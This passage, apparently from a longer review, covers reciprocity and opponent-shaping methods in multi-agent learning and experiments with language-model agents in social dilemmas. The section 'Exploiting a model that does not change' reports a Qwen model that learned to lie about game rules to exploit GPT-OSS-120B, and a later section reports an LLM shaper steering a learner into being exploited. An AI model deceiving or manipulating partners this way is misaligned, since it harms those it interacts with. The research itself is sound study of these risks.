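A positive balance means the partner has given more than it received. Helping the partner then earns a reward, and harming it brings a penalty. A negative balance reverses both.

Suppose the partner in Coins unexpectedly takes one of the Reciprocator's coins. The Reciprocator loses 2 points, and the balance falls to −2. If the Reciprocator then takes one of the partner's coins, its influence is −2, so it gets an internal reward of (−2) × (−2) = 4 as well as 1 point for the coin, and the balance returns to zero.

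If the Reciprocator steals a coin when the balance is zero, it gets no internal penalty. But the theft raises the balance to 2, so a second theft would bring an internal reward of −4.

### What a selfish learner learns from a Reciprocator

A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator learns to leave the wrong coin alone, even if it doesn't care about its partner or know how the partner works. Taking the coin gains it 1 point, but it later loses 2 when the Reciprocator retaliates, so its estimate of the value of taking the coin falls.

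The retaliation has to come soon enough to outweigh what the learner gained. Zhou and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96, so a loss of 2 points outweighs an immediate gain of 1 only if it comes within 16 steps. The retaliation also has to depend on what the learner did, because if the Reciprocator would have taken the coin anyway, the learner has no reason to change.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the program could calculate returns exactly. The payoff was about −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two of the opponents, LOLA and M-FOS, are designed to influence how their partners learn.

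| First agent and second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner and selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator and selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA and selfish learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and selfish learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator and LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator and M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |

The selfish learner did almost as well with the Reciprocator as two cooperators do together. M-FOS earned slightly more than the Reciprocator but exploited it far less than it exploited the selfish learner.

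In Coins, a selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator came to prefer its own coins, and both earned positive returns. M-FOS mostly reached the coins before the learner did, instead of changing which coins the learner took. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each in 32 steps, compared with about 2 that an earlier paper had reported for LOLA when it had to estimate its partner's policy.

When the program had to estimate returns from sampled games, the Reciprocator cooperated less steadily. It first taught the selfish learner to cooperate. Once the learner did so reliably, its help matched the Reciprocator's expectations and no longer counted as positive influence. The Reciprocator's own reward then had more influence on its behaviour, and it began to defect. This harmed the learner, which started to defect too, until the internal reward led the Reciprocator to cooperate again and the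 cycle repeated.

LASE has the same weakness. Both agents measure help against a baseline of what they expect, so they can gradually stop counting a reliable partner's help. Zhou and colleagues slow this down by training the baseline on several past episodes, which also makes it harder for a partner to manipulate.

The Reciprocator needs to observe the state, the actions and the partner's reward, and to estimate both players' influence. The weight on its internal reward is set by hand, at 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins. The experiments cover only pairs of agents.

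### Opponent shaping

LOLA and M-FOS are examples of opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence what its partner learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides these methods into two families. Methods in the first, such as LOLA, include the partner's next learning step in the agent's own update. Suppose x stands for the agent's policy and y for its partner's. An ordinary learner improves its return J(x, y) and treats y as fixed. LOLA improves

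J(x, y + Δy)

where Δy is the step that the agent expects the partner to take. Since Δy depends on x, the agent can learn to behave in ways that lead the partner to update in its favour.

The calculation requires knowledge of the partner's learning rule, and the estimates are noisy. It also looks only one learning step ahead.

M-FOS belongs to the second family, which treats the partner's whole course of learning as a game. The agent watches the partner learn over many episodes and discovers by trial and error how to influence it. The agent doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule, but it must repeatedly start over with an untrained partner, which is possible in a simulation but rarely with a stranger.

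Opponent shaping has no built-in concern for the partner. M-FOS used its influence to gain at the selfish learner's expense, while the Reciprocator's internal reward discourages one-sided gains. Advantage alignment, a later shaping method, is less clearly distinct from the Reciprocator. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which multiplies the agent's own past advantages by its partner's current advantage, much as the Reciprocator multiplies its balance by its influence.

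### Conditional cooperation without the partner's rewards

In October 2026, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues presented a successor to amTFT that learns only from its own reward (*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*). For each action it considers, the agent predicts the partner's response, then swaps the roles and uses its own value function to estimate how well the partner would do. This makes the same golden-rule assumption as empathic Q-learning, although the agents also cooperated in tests where their payoffs had different sizes but were ranked in the same order.

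The agent learns a cooperative policy by adding the partner's estimated value to its own, and a hostile policy by subtracting it. While cooperating, it keeps a running total of how much less it gains from the partner's moves than it would expect to gain from a cooperator's. When the total passes a threshold, it follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. An amTFT agent instead calculates how long each punishment must last.

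Morri and colleagues tested the agent with a selfish PPO learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, an agent that always used the cooperative policy earned 0.7 on average, while the PPO learner earned 3.7. These averages show exploitation in the strict sense, but the agent's return varied by 0.8, so some runs were less clear than others.

Switching between the two policies removed the problem. The table shows the two players' combined return in each game. One of the games is the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10 and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

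| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with a switching agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In these runs, the switching agent learned both policies while playing with the PPO learner. When Morri and colleagues trained the policies beforehand, the result in the Traveler's Dilemma rose to 19.3.

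Switching did not help in a two-player version of Cleanup. The combined return was 18 ± 5 with an agent that always cooperated and 16 ± 2 with one that switched, compared with 14 ± 5 for two PPO learners. The switching agent tried to disable its partner with a beam about twice as often as the cooperative one did. Its partner cleaned somewhat more but collected fewer apples. All these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Punishment seems less useful when the main difficulty is dividing the work, and disabling a partner also stops it from cleaning.

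### When punishment goes wrong

An agent that punishes defectors will sometimes punish a cooperator by mistake. If the partner also punishes defectors, the two can get stuck punishing each other. Suppose two amTFT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each punishing any defection for one round, and one wrongly thinks the other has defected. It punishes in the next round. The other sees an unprovoked defection and punishes in the round after that, just as the first returns to cooperation. They keep alternating in this way, and each earns an average of 2 instead of 3. With two rounds of punishment, the average falls to 1.67.

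The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes no errors and that the partner knows when amTFT is punishing it. A threshold above 1 would stop the exchange in this example, because the second agent would overlook a single defection. But a higher threshold also lets an exploiter take more before the agent responds. In Coins, two amTFT agents scored 63 each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators, so false alarms probably lowered their scores only slightly.

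Errors become more likely when an agent cannot see what its partner did. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), Peysakhovich and Lerer had agents judge partners by their own rewards. An agent keeps cooperating if it earns as much as it would expect to earn with a cooperative partner. It doesn't need to see its partner's actions, but it can mistake bad luck for betrayal. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents need to understand intentions as well as consequences.

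Limited information also affected LASE, making the share of its reward that it gave away more variable. In Coins, it gave away an average of 22 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to about 5 points when the researchers let LASE see what its partner saw.

### Larger groups

In a group, withdrawing help from an exploiter can also hurt agents that cooperate. The earlier three-player public goods game has two contributors and one free-rider. If one contributor punishes the free-rider by no longer contributing, the free-rider and the other contributor each lose 0.6. The other contributor may then conclude that the first has become selfish.

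Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because a defection then has only one possible source. LASE can direct gifts at individuals, as envious agents can direct fines, but it has to estimate each agent's effect separately. In a larger version of Cleanup, a group of eight LASE agents and no selfish agents earned 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained reciprocating agents alongside selfish ones in five-player games. They report that the reciprocators led the wider group to more cooperative outcomes, so reciprocity can work with more than two players.

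Attribution is harder still when agents rely on reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) uses a donation game in which one agent gives up some reward to help another, and the recipient then rates the donor. Future partners decide whether to help the donor partly based on such ratings. An agent's action can therefore affect several other agents' decisions before it affects the agent's own reward.

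Lin and colleagues had a selfish learner model the other agents from public information and calculate how its actions and ratings would affect their behaviour and, in turn, its own reward. The other agents followed fixed rules that took reputation into account. The learner reached 99 per cent of the return from full cooperation, while standard algorithms learned to treat every partner alike. This shows that a selfish agent can learn to cooperate with conditional cooperators, but it doesn't show how such a group would form or whether it could withstand agents that give false ratings.

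*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a suite of test games, includes a six-agent game in which sanctions become stronger if an agent keeps defecting and weaker once it cooperates again. This limits the damage from a single mistake, but agents still have to identify the offender.

### Altruism or prudence

One way to tell whether a conditional cooperator is altruistic is to see how it treats a partner that cannot retaliate. When paired with an unconditional cooperator in Coins, a defector earned 109 points and amTFT earned 69. amTFT therefore gave up 40 points that a merely prudent agent would have taken, since its partner would not have punished it for taking them.

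Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that amTFT earned more than a greedy agent when its partner could learn, so it would be a sensible choice even for a designer who cared only about their own agent's return. The designer's motives can differ from the agent's, as they did with the prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt.

LASE and the Reciprocator are closer to gratitude than to altruism, since both respond to what a partner has done for them. In the rescue experiments of Tong and colleagues, the person trapped in a vat cannot affect anyone else's return, so LASE would give them nothing. A Reciprocator's balance would stay at zero, so it would get no internal reward for a rescue. An amTFT agent would free the person if its cooperative training included their reward and they gained more from the rescue than the agent lost.

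The Reciprocator's internal reward can make it retaliate in ways that harm it, even against a partner that will never learn from the punishment, so it isn't simply prudent either.

amTFT sets an agent's concern for its partner separately from its protection against exploitation. The cooperative policy determines how much the agent does for a partner that cooperates, and the threshold and α determine how much it will lose to one that doesn't. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that designers can train the cooperative policy on other goals, such as Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse utility, and keep the same switching rule.

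## Language-model agents among greedy partners

Most of the learning agents described so far begin training with no habits for dealing with others, but a large language model has already acquired some from human writing and from the later training that makes it a helpful assistant. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether cooperative habits survive when a model learns from its own reward, and whether they protect it from a greedy partner.

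### Three games and a drift towards greed

Each of their three games has two players and lasts ten rounds. The first is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 5. This game is probably in the language models' training data, so the researchers removed its name and labelled the moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know the values. They claim quantities at the same time, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.

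Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim coins. If the player with the winning hand always gets all the coins, each player averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5. A player with the losing hand gains 5 by claiming everything, and its partner loses 50.

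Piche and colleagues first trained each model on its own reward with a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The games in a group all start from the same random conditions. A move's advantage is the return that followed it minus the average return in the other games of the group.

Small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in each of the three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their payoffs started above the greedy payoff and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully to each other and then claimed all the coins.

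### Exploiting a model that does not change

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise its own reward in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-OSS-120B did not learn during the games. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to gain at its expense, and the gap kept growing.

This time the Qwen model learned to lie. When it had scissors against rock, for example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, also accepted them in a single training run. Both deceived models used low reasoning effort, and newer or more careful models might notice the deception.

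### How advantage alignment produces reciprocity

Piche and colleagues wanted models that cooperate without being exploitable. They adapted advantage alignment, a form of opponent shaping that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An ordinary policy gradient weights each move by the agent's own advantage, Aₜ. Advantage alignment uses the weight

Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ

where Bₜ is the partner's advantage at the current step, and the sum runs over the agent's own advantages at all earlier steps k, with recent ones counting more. Here β sets the strength of the extra term and has nothing to do with guilt, while γ is the discount factor.

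If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and the rule reinforces moves that help the partner; if it has done worse, the rule reinforces moves that hurt the partner. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and defecting has 1 and −3. The table shows the weight on each move when βγ is 0.5 and the sum is 2 after recent gains or −2 after recent losses.

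| Move | Own reward only | Summed rewards | Advantage alignment after gains | Advantage alignment after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Defect | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

An agent that learns from the sum of both rewards learns to cooperate whatever has happened before. With advantage alignment, the agent becomes more likely to cooperate if its partner has treated it well and less likely if its partner has treated it badly, which gives the partner a reason to treat it well. The derivation of advantage alignment assumes that the partner favours moves with higher expected returns.

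During training the rule needs the partner's advantages, and so its rewards. The finished model sees only what an ordinary player would see.

### Results against cooperators and defectors

Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each game. They compared it with defectors and unconditional cooperators, which they programmed by hand in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, they trained the defectors on their own reward and the cooperators on summed rewards. Each cell gives the first agent's average return per round, then its partner's.

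| Pair | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9, 49.9 | about 128 each |
| Two defectors | 27.5, 27.5 | 82.5, 82.5 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5, 50.6 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| Two aligned agents | 41.6, 41.6 | 109.8, 109.8 |
| Aligned agent and cooperator | 44.9, 37.1 | 134.0, 102.7 |
| Aligned agent and defector | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |

The defectors exploit the cooperators in the strict sense in both games, but only barely in Trust-and-Split, where they earn 0.7 more than two cooperators do. An honest cooperator that always claimed the coins when it had the winning hand would average 25 in that game, so the trained cooperators probably also misjudged some rounds.

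An aligned agent loses much less than the cooperator. When paired with a defector in Trust-and-Split, it earns 1.3 less per round than it would under mutual defection, whereas the cooperator earns 10 less. Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates in the first round and then defects.

Two of the eight training runs failed and produced greedy agents, which distorts the averages. In Trust-and-Split, if those two behaved like the trained defectors, the other six earned about 46 with copies of themselves and about 43 with a cooperator, who also earned about 43. Most of the apparent exploitation of cooperators in that game would then come from the failed runs. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives about 131 for the six successful agents and 114 for the cooperators, so these agents did take advantage of partners that never retaliated.

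The researchers also trained a new Qwen model to maximise its own reward against a fixed aligned agent in Trust-and-Split. The Qwen model found no way to exploit the agent and learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of learner had profited from lying to GPT-OSS-120B.

The method takes careful tuning. When β was too small, agents turned greedy, and when it was too large, they could satisfy the rule by doing badly for themselves. The final values were 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three games. Agents played half their training games against earlier versions of themselves, and without this the average in Split No-Comm fell to the greedy level. When Piche and colleagues tried the Qwen settings on Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

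Prompting worked less well than training. Models prompted to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

### Shaping a model that is still learning

A model that keeps learning from its partners has a different weakness, because a partner can influence what it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests this with copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Two ordinary learners defected and earned 1 each.

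The researchers then replaced one learner with a shaper. The remaining learner updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt included a running count of earlier outcomes, so it could discover how its behaviour affected what the learner did later.

The shaper eventually earned 3.96 per round, close to the maximum of 4, and the learner earned 0.10. The learner therefore cooperated with a defector in almost every round, although it would have earned 1 by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Learners that initially cooperated only a quarter of the time did no better, earning 0.07.

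This is exploitation in the strict sense, even though the victim learned only from its own reward, so selfishness alone doesn't protect a learner from being exploited.

The same influence can benefit both sides. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged, all runs reached mutual cooperation. The shaper earned 5.88 (about 3 in the original payoffs) and the learner earned 2.86.

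They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. The stable outcome was then for the shaper to cooperate while the learner defected, as the payoffs in the first section imply. With the bonus for mutual cooperation, the shaper still does better by defecting against a defector, so it cooperates only if the learner does, like an agent with guilt.

These experiments cover one small model that answers with a single word or letter. A deployed model with fixed weights cannot fall into this trap, but lies can still mislead it.

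### Altruistic rewards in language models

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are the closest counterpart to the prosocial agents of earlier sections, because they learn from the sum of both rewards, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of 0.5. They did very well with each other and badly with a greedy partner, as the public goods calculations would suggest.

There seems to be no comparable test of a language model trained with penalties for envy and guilt. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes close by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on example decisions that follow from a chosen utility function. Its "moral" agent has κ = 0.5 and α = β = 0. If the symbols have the meanings used earlier, this agent's utility function takes into account what would happen if both players acted alike but includes no penalty for envy or guilt.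 Fine-tuning changed the agent's behaviour substantially, though its choices sometimes conflicted with its stated beliefs.

An inequity-averse model might resist greedy partners better than the cooperators did, but it would still be vulnerable to the false reports discussed earlier. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted false claims about what the coins were worth to its partner.

### Fairness as a habit

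Models sometimes behave as if they had such preferences without being trained to have them. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), models watched one player divide 30 dollars with another. They could accept the division and collect 10 dollars, or give up part of that to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, often paid to punish unfair divisions, which a purely selfish player would not do. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that models in another social dilemma fell into egoistic and altruistic types, and that these types persisted when the prompts changed.

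Researchers can also describe such behaviour with a utility function that the model was not trained to maximise. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) does this for Google's Gemini Pro in a game where two firms choose how much to produce. Selfish firms produce 5 units each, and cooperative ones produce 3.75. The agents moved from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds. When the researchers made one firm overproduce, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its rival cut back.

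Yao and colleagues conclude that the agent's concern for its rival's profit fell to zero after the overproduction. The evidence is weak, because they infer two weights, one on the rival's profit and one on equal output, from a single choice. No concern for the rival's profit and a weight of 1 on equal output would explain the response, but so would a slight wish to harm the rival and no interest in equal output. The prompt they publish for their other game tells agents to signal cooperation and punish exploitation, so the models may have reciprocated because they were told to.

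### Whether models adjust to what others do

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether fair behaviour responds to circumstances in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool totals less than 120, an equal share of which is 20 per player, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing if p is below one half, and by contributing exactly 120 if p is above one half.

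Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where a contribution only destroys the contributor's money. Altruism cannot explain the zero-risk contributions, because they benefit nobody. An agent that had an explicit altruistic reward and understood the game would keep its units in that case.

The researchers then reworded the prompt in neutral terms and told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, average contributions fell from 20.9 to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 18.0 to 4.8 for Qwen3-235B, though Grok 4.20 still contributed 36.7. Neutral wording alone had little effect, so much of the apparent generosity depended on the prompt not stating the player's goal.

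To test whether models respond to their partners, Huynh and colleagues placed each one with five players that followed a fixed rule. The group cannot reach the target if all five always contribute nothing, and it reaches the target without the model's help if all five always contribute 4, so the model's best response in both cases is to contribute nothing. The table shows how much the models gave per game, with the amount given after the outcome was settled in parentheses.

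| Model | Partners give 4 each round | Partners give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 (0.0) | 8.5 (0.0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 (0.0) | 13.8 (0.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.3 (1.1) | 7.8 (0.1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.4 (8.1) | 29.9 (12.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 32.9 (16.2) | 30.7 (11.1) |

Some early contributions were reasonable, because the models did not yet have evidence that their partners would never change. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing once further contributions were useless. Qwen and Grok continued, possibly because they miscalculated the running total, which the game did not display. Qwen gave more to partners that gave nothing. These partners did not exploit Qwen, because the group missed the target anyway and they gained nothing from its contributions.

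In groups of two different models, players could free-ride. Everyone in a group faces the same risk, so whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff unless a catastrophe is certain. Grok contributed the most and earned less than every model it played with. When grouped with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units.

Free-riding could also make the whole group miss its target. Qwen often gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games.

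Huynh and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate agents that copy higher earners. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen, and groups reached the target less often than with randomly chosen models. With 30 agents and random groups, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

### Changing the rules of the game

A designer can also leave agents' preferences alone and make cooperation pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, point out that prosocial prompts and fine-tuning help only if users and model providers choose to apply them. They instead told every model to maximise its own points and tested several mechanisms, which change the rules but still let players defect:

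- With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players change partners each round and see a new partner's recent record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance what it will do. For example, it might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
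- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A contract that makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to the cooperator leaves each with 1.5. Even a selfish player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

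Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in this game, as well as in the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The scores below are 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The second column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
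| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, and selection eliminated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected almost every time. Cooperation in the other rows therefore came mainly from the rules. The models' written reasoning supports this, since it usually appealed to self-interest and almost never to inequity aversion.

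Reputation worked poorly as a way to sustain cooperation, even though cooperation can be a stable outcome under it. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers with no record. They punished defectors but did not reward cooperators, so a good reputation brought little benefit.

The benefits also varied by model. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85, while GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would score under full cooperation, and Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be too generous under contracts, so a model can do poorly even under rules that help the group.

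Selection raised cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts because models that handled the rules badly became rare. But the simulation included only these six models, none of them trained to exploit the mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with specially trained agents to future work.
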